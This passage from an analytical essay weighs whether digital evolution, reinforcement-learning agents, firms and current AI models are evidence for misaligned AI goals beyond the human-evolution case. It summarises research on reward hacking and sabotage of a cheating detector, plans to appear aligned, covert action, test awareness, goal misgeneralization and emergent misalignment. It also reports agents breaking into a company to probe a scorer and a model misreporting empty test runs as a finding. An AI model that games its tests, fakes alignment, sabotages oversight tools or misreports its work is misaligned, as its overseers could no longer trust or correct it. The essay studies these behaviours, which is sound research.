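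Pope also roughly estimated how much each kind of evidence should influence our expectations about an AI's values. He gave human learning about 60%, human evolution about 4%, and everything else, including experiments on neural networks, 36%. He later moved much of the weight to the experiments. One reason he gave human evolution only 4% was that it was not a test of whether selection can produce a desire for fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies, and none of our ancestors could have wanted inclusive genetic fitness more than the others did, because none of them had the concept.

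Pope considered it encouraging that people vary a great deal in how much they care about others. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. He argued that if 10 bits make such a difference, the process that makes people kind can probably be improved. But variation within a range is a poor guide to what is possible beyond it. The tallest of 1,000 men is much taller than average, but this doesn't suggest that men could be bred to be several times taller.

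One critic objected that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals much worse. Defenders pointed to vegans and to parents, who have enormous power over their children. These examples show that the strong can care for the weak, but not that they usually do, because natural selection gave parents special drives towards their own children and vegans are a small minority.

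Another critic asked what would count as failure, since people can't fail to learn human values if those are whatever people learn to value. Pope answered that the brain's rewards are the nearest thing to a training measure, and that people don't maximise them. Parents who care more about their children than about feeling good are misaligned with their rewards in this sense, and we admire their reasons.

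This gives Turner and Pope a good case for studying people's lives to learn how a given set of rewards shapes values. But we can't learn from them what a different set of rewards would do, because the billions of people with different upbringings have all had human reward circuits. When a reader imagined a snake with human intelligence growing up in human society, Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things because it would lack those circuits.

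### Creatures that fell over

Computers can run evolution quickly and with other rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them.

In the 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how fast they moved. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle, but he got tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring. In another project, an evolutionary program had to repair faulty software for sorting lists, and its tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The program found a repair that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers to be out of order.

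In both stories, the winner did very well on the measure, but the people who chose it had overlooked something. This supports the first of the three problems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training may reward something other than what the makers think they are asking for. It isn't evidence for the second, that a system may come to want something other than what the training rewards, because a falling tower doesn't want anything.

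A third story comes closer to what people fear from AI. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This seemed to work for a while, but then copying speeds rose. The programs had evolved to respond to inputs that occurred only in the test, where they stopped copying themselves and so escaped deletion. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Some programs evolved to use their speed-increasing tricks at random, for example half the time, so some of them passed the test and then copied themselves faster outside it.

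These programs could not understand a test. A fox breeder can trust a test of tameness partly because foxes can't work out what it is for, but Ofria's result suggests that this isn't enough to make a test reliable. If anything in the test differs from ordinary life, selection can favour a creature that reacts to the difference without understanding it.

Lehman and colleagues gathered these stories because they were surprising. They had little reason to include evolved creatures that simply learned to walk, so nobody can use the collection to estimate how often such surprises happen.

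Other experiments have produced counts of both successes and failures. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski et al., 2003) describes the evolution of self-copying programs that gained extra computing time by performing logical operations. The most complex operation compared two strings of digits and reported where they matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the complex one. This is modest evidence that the difficulty of evolving intelligence depended heavily on whether the intermediate steps were useful.

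Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of AI models that people select with an imperfect test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. If test scores and true values are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection removes low-scoring beliefs and keeps high-scoring ones, half of which are harmful, so the deceptive share rises. Across 50 runs, it averaged about 35% by the end. When scores and values matched perfectly, the deceptive share fell to zero.

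Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster, without much effect on where it settled. In a version where only 10% of the beliefs came from a harmful, high-scoring cluster, the final deceptive share was still about 32%. These results illustrate the danger of a weak test, but they follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated models don't think or learn, so the simulation can't show how an intelligent system would respond to testing.

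### A coin at the end of the level

Gradient descent has produced simple examples of the second problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to play video games. Goal misgeneralization means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, as Yudkowsky's argument implies they would. During training, running to the end and looking for the coin would have earned the same score, so nothing in the training favoured looking for the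 coin.

Another of their games resembles the story of the sweet tooth. An agent earns points by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth collecting a key. Langosco and colleagues then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agents kept collecting keys they had no use for, much as people keep eating sugar when they already have plenty of food.

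The researchers also moved the coin in some of the training levels, a remedy that natural selection couldn't have planned. Moving it in even a few percent of the levels made the failure much less common. They could choose this remedy because they knew which two goals the original training didn't distinguish. Developers of a more capable system might not know that.

Researchers can also rerun this kind of experiment many times. In one of the original mazes, agents learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most went to the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Agents whose training was identical except for the random seed could end up with different preferences. If we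 had seen only one such agent, we might have invented a deep explanation for a preference that a different seed could have changed.

These are early results from small systems, and the word "goal" overstates what the agents had. An agent that runs right may have no more of a plan than a moth flying towards a lamp. It can't understand what the designers wanted, notice that it has been in training, or invent the equivalent of contraception. The experiments therefore support the claim that training can leave a wrong goal in place, but they provide little evidence about whether a system that understood its training would keep one.

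### What profit selects

Firms contain general intelligence, so they might seem to answer Yudkowsky's objection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the drivers on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly suppose that they had planned their route well. Similarly, profitable firms survive whether or not anyone in them was trying to maximise profit.

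Firms that control their costs and drop products that lose money tend to survive competition. But competition didn't produce the intelligence of their employees, who were already intelligent when they were hired. It also doesn't make employees want profit for its own sake, which is why firms pay them wages and bonuses.

Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that selection among firms can't build up complex designs the way selection among organisms does, because firms don't copy themselves accurately. A successful bakery may open a second shop, but the new shop has different staff and habits, and may lack some of what made the first one work. Much of the improvement in firms comes from managers who study what works and make deliberate changes.

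That makes firms a better comparison for AI developers than for evolution. Owners know what measure they care about, can explain it to their staff, and can supervise them. Even so, when the American bank Wells Fargo set its staff demanding targets for the number of accounts they sold to each customer, employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By 2017 the bank estimated there might have been 3.5 million of them. The staff understood what the bank wanted, but they pursued the target because their pay and jobs depended on it.

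Firms also matter to the argument because they make AI. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats the technology economy and the AI research industry together as the optimizer that corresponds to natural selection. On this view, we should ask how well competing companies turn human wishes into products. Their record on cars or phones is relevant, but those products don't have goals.

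### How many cases is eight billion people?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many had developed their customs independently. If fifty of them had copied a custom from the same neighbour, Tylor had counted one invention fifty times.

Statisticians can put a number on this problem. Suppose there are n cases, each with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The correlation is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same way. The variance of their average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth, is

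variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

If the cases were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally reliable average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between cases | 2 cases | 12 cases | 8 billion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
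| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 100 |

As the number of cases n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between cases. With a correlation of 0.9, eight billion people count as about 1.1 independent cases, and another eight billion would add almost nothing.

The right correlation to use, meaning the share of the variation that comes from causes the cases have in common, depends on what we want to know. If we ask whether intelligent minds in general come to love their young, the correlation between two humans is probably very high, because minds with other origins might differ from ours so much that all humans would look alike beside them. Yudkowsky is therefore right to count humanity as roughly one case on this question.

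Now suppose we ask how a child with human drives learns a language. Here we take the shared genome as given, so it no longer makes the cases redundant. Upbringing varies, and a child in Peru and a child in Finland are nearly independent tests of its effects. Turner and Pope are right that we have a great many cases for this question. Questions about moral values probably fall between these two, because children in the same culture learn from many of the same people and books.

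Researchers can't work out the first of these correlations by studying humans alone, because measuring how much minds of different origins vary requires minds of at least two origins. Anyone who says that humanity counts as 1.1 cases, or as two, is therefore guessing about minds we haven't seen.

The same problem affects trained networks. The 1,000 agents in the maze differed in their random starting numbers but shared a game, a design and a training method. They are excellent evidence about how much luck matters in that set-up, but much weaker evidence about gradient descent in general. Each agent learned from all 100,000 of Langosco and colleagues' levels, so the levels don't count as separate cases of goal formation.

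A case must be relevant to AI, which the relevance weight measures, as well as independent of other cases. The most useful cases would share with AI the cause we are asking about, and share as little as possible with one another. Small trained agents are relevant because they too learn by gradient descent, but they have a lot in common with one another. Digital evolution is more independent of them but less like AI training.

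### Where one case still has to do the work

Suppose ten kinds of optimizer had each produced something that departed from the intended measure in new conditions, and the correlation between them was 0.3. They would count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent cases. Laplace's rule of succession would then give a 3.7/4.7, or 79%, chance that the next kind would do the same, compared with 67% after one case and 92% after ten independent ones. Even 79% is too high if people noticed these optimizers because something had gone wrong with them.

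Including other optimizers therefore strengthens the modest claim that training can leave a system with a goal its trainers didn't intend. We no longer need contraception to show this, because engineers can produce the effect repeatedly in a video game. The same experiments show that more varied training can help correct such goals, which strengthens the case for optimism about correcting them. Studies of human lives can add a great deal about how rewards turn into values, provided a system's rewards resemble ours.

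This evidence gives less support to claims about very capable systems. The agents in the games couldn't think about their own training. People can think about their rewards, and often decide not to pursue them, but they all have human brains. So the claim that a new kind of general intelligence will keep the wrong goals after it understands what its makers wanted still rests only on the human case and whatever theory someone brings to it.

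Other optimizers give even less support to the prediction of a sudden jump. The falling towers, coin-chasing agents and profitable bakeries didn't suddenly gain general abilities. Hanson's changes in economic growth were sudden compared with what came before, but they happened to humans, so they aren't independent of the human case. Even defenders of the sharp left turn can point to no example in this wider class except humans. Anyone who agrees with Pope that human evolution is a poor guide to the abilities of trained AIs will find little in these other optimizers to replace it.

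## Are today's AI systems a second case?

None of those optimizers produced a general intelligence, but AI training may now have done so. The best AI systems of late 2026 can finish some research tasks that take a person most of a working day. If they are generally intelligent, human evolution is no longer the only known case, and we can check whether they turned out like humans.

### How general is general?

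Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, make the strongest published case that it has already happened. Their article is a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they don't rely on a single decisive test. They look at increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. It begins with basic literacy and adequate conversation, goes on to expert work such as PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and ends with revolutionary scientific discovery. They think current models have reached the expert level. They don't require revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They conclude that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", a line that the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes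 in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

There is good evidence that an AI system can pass for human in a short conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, then had people chat for five minutes with both the model and a human. When asked which was the human, people chose the model 73% of the time.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The difference matters because many people use "AGI" for a machine that could do almost any job, which general intelligence doesn't require. Ice Age hunters, for example, were generally intelligent even though most of them would have been bad at a job like accounting.

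In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), points out that neither man defined AGI and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage proposed a test of ten tasks, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. An ordinary teenager can do some of the tasks, such as learning almost any new video game within hours, but almost no one could do others, such as writing books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize.

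The best evidence against calling these systems AGI comes from tests on ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results by the standard for human employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but each met only 65% of the requirements on average, so a person would have had to reject or revise their work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models. Newer versions came out in November, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard.

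METR found a similar weakness. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

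However, failing at a job doesn't show that something lacks general intelligence, since most people would also fail at Epoch's work without training. The comparison with human evolution depends on whether a system can learn and solve problems in fields that played no part in its formation. The ARC-AGI-3 test comes fairly close to measuring this. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

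The next table gives ARC Prize's scores for Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz relays the later scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The table also gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, from *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 62.7% (September) | 70.3% (November) |
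| ARC-AGI-3, set-up that preserves earlier reasoning | 99.9% (September) | 100% (November) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how long AI can work alone, and that the gap is growing. The bottom row of the table has evidence for both sides. Success nearly tripled in seven months, but the AI still failed at two out of three tasks, a rate few employers would accept from a person.

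The top two rows show how much a model's performance depends on keeping its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. People can always do this, and they also keep what they learn for years. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it loses whatever it works out during a game unless someone saves a record and shows it to the model again.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick says that an AI can "almost" match most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions, but the model read the code that controls the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. It also chose a question about company registrations, found the data and wrote a clever economics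 paper. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

A person who could do all this would certainly count as generally intelligent. The systems of late 2026 therefore seem to have general intelligence with serious gaps, especially in noticing when their work has gone wrong and in remembering what they learn while working.

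Today's AI systems also make the oldest inference from human evolution much less important. They already show that engineers can build a machine that solves problems in many fields, so we can answer that question without deciding how lucky our ancestors were. But the engineers trained these systems on an enormous amount of human writing. Their success doesn't show that they could have built such machines before humans had written down much of what they know.

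### Villains, cheats and rule-followers

Natural selection favored fitness, and people evolved to want things that used to correlate with it, such as sugar and sex. A trained model could similarly pursue something that merely correlated with a high score in training. It could also pursue the score itself, or what its developers intended.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's finished model GPT-4o a little more training on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and the retrained one gave them less often on a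 wider set of questions. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model hostile, although the code was the same. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people insecure code, and then to have behaved like that assistant in general.

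This result doesn't closely resemble the human pattern, and no one at OpenAI intended it. Selection had to build the human sweet tooth over a very long time, whereas GPT-4o had already been trained on text about thousands of villains before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it. The human pattern could still be stretched to cover the result, since a malicious assistant would write insecure code, so malice went along with a high score.

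Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started from a more ordinary fault in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then rewarded it for passing tests in environments that Anthropic had used to train real models and that they knew allowed cheating. One trick was to make a program stop early and report success before the tests could fail. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned.

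The cheating is nearly the opposite of what happened with humans. Selection measured humans by how many offspring they left, but people want many other things, such as sex. This model pursued the measure itself, passing the test, and ignored the working program that the test was supposed to check. The sabotage is harder to classify, because it neither raised the model's score nor served any purpose its trainers had.

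MacDiarmid and colleagues also added an instruction to the training tasks saying that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The actions and rewards were the same as before, so the difference must have come from the instruction, which changed what cheating implied about the model. Human evolution could not have included such a remedy, because natural selection cannot explain anything to the organisms it shapes.

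Training has also sometimes produced roughly the behavior developers wanted in situations it didn't cover. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and withholding important information. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

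This result resembles the intended goal, but some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested. The trained models remarked more often that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that a model acts covertly less often because of such thoughts in its reasoning. Ofria's self-copying programs also behaved well in his test environment, although they had no concept of a test.

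Some people think the latest models show a similar concern with examiners. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would approve of, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgment, not a measurement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded the following month that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

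If these judgments are right, some models have come closer to wanting the measure itself than people ever did. The likely reason is that language models have read a great deal about tests and graders, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness. This counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which training hard on a measure doesn't produce a desire for it. The result isn't very reassuring for developers, since a system that values its score above the task can do a lot of damage to raise that score.

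### How much did they copy from us?

All of these models learned from human writing before anyone rewarded them, so a model's desire for approval, for example, may come from that writing and not from the rewards. In that case the model is partly a copy of the human case, and treating it as a second case would count the same evidence twice.

There is good evidence of copying. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become misaligned in the way Betley's did. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strong in these models and that, in ordinary text, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model start to misbehave, while weakening it improved a misaligned model's behavior. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough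 to return a misaligned model to normal.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied how much of the training text was about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training shrank these differences but didn't eliminate them. These were small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the ones that companies sell. Even so, it is hard to see how a model's goals could be an independent second case if adding some documents can change them this much.

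A calculation shows how quickly copying weakens the evidence. Take two hypotheses about the desire for approval. Under the first, trained minds in general tend to develop it, and a mind never exposed to human culture would do so 90% of the time. Under the second, the desire is a human peculiarity, and such a mind would develop it only 10% of the time. Suppose there is also some chance that a model copies the desire from text, in which case it will have the desire whichever hypothesis is true.

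| Chance that the model copied the desire | How strongly finding it favours "minds in general" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

With a 90% chance of copying, finding the desire in a model provides almost no evidence about other minds. If the model lacked the desire, copying couldn't explain that, so the evidence would be 9 to 1 in favour of the desire being peculiar to humans, however likely copying was. The most informative traits are therefore those that are common in human writing but that models fail to develop. If a model trained on ten thousand novels about jealousy never acted jealously when it had the chance, that would be good evidence that jealousy depends on something in the human brain or in human life.

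It is hard to tell where AI systems' tendency to seek good scores comes from. It looks unlike anything that selection gave our ancestors, which suggests that it came from the training rather than from human writing. But many students ask online what will be in the exam, so models may have learned it from text like that.

Training on rewards should make models less dependent on people. The result of a computer proof check doesn't depend on what humans are like, so the more such checks shape a model's behaviour, the more we can learn from it about training in general. AlphaZero needed no human examples, and Yudkowsky notes in his list for MIRI that it surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day. But it could play only board games, and every system with a serious claim to general intelligence has started from human text.

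AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models amount to far fewer independent cases than there are companies. On questions about goals, current models are at best a partial repeat of the human case, a bit like Neanderthals.

### Too weak to count, or close enough?

Even if models had copied nothing, Yudkowsky would give their present behaviour little weight. His list treats a rise in intelligence as a drastic change of situation, because a more capable system has new options and probably new ways of thinking. A problem may then appear for the first time, or return after developers thought they had fixed it. On this view, a model that can't reliably set up a pilot experiment hasn't reached the point where we would expect trouble, just as people hadn't before contraception.

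The strength of this reply depends on which ability mattered in humans. People had to understand how sex leads to children and then find a way to prevent conception. Current models have something like this ability when they work with software. They can identify themselves as systems trained by developers, they sometimes recognise a test, and they find ways to score well that nobody planned. They are much worse at pursuing a goal for months, and they can't remake their surroundings as farmers and chemists did. We should therefore not be reassured by the fact that no model has yet departed from its training on anything like the human scale.

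The same reply also makes bad results less informative. If o3 was too weak for its 0.4% rate of covert action to be reassuring, GPT-4o may have been too weak for its talk of enslaving humans to be alarming. Yudkowsky could say that the cases differ because a capable AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people are watching, whereas an AI with good goals has no comparable reason to behave badly. He would be right, but developers can work on failures they can see, and adding one instruction removed most of the misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment.

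Yudkowsky's list does allow for such experiments. Researchers who correctly foresee a problem in more capable systems could try to produce it early in a weaker one and study it there. MacDiarmid and colleagues did roughly this when they gave their model methods of cheating and observed the results. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can foresee all the dangerous problems, produce each of them in the right form, and find solutions that still work later. Developers can partly check whether solutions still work by testing each one on every new model. If the instruction about cheating worked less well on each more capable model, that would be a reason to take his warning more seriously.

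The best argument on the other side is that current models, despite their gaps, are much closer to future AI than evolution was. Their developers use gradient descent, train on text and rewards, and can inspect and retrain the result. The next generation will probably come from the same companies using variations of the same methods. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have dangerous goals. They believe the human case points to 90% but give it a relevance weight of only 0.1, so by itself it raises their estimate by 6 percentage points. If they think current models point to 50% and give them a weight of 0.6, the models by themselves raise it by 12 points.

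But this closeness may not last. Training on rewards has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and later systems may owe more of their behaviour to it and less to human text. Developers may also build systems that keep learning for months after release, which would fill one of the largest gaps in today's models. Such a system would resemble a person more than GPT-4o does, so evidence from human lives would become more relevant to AI.
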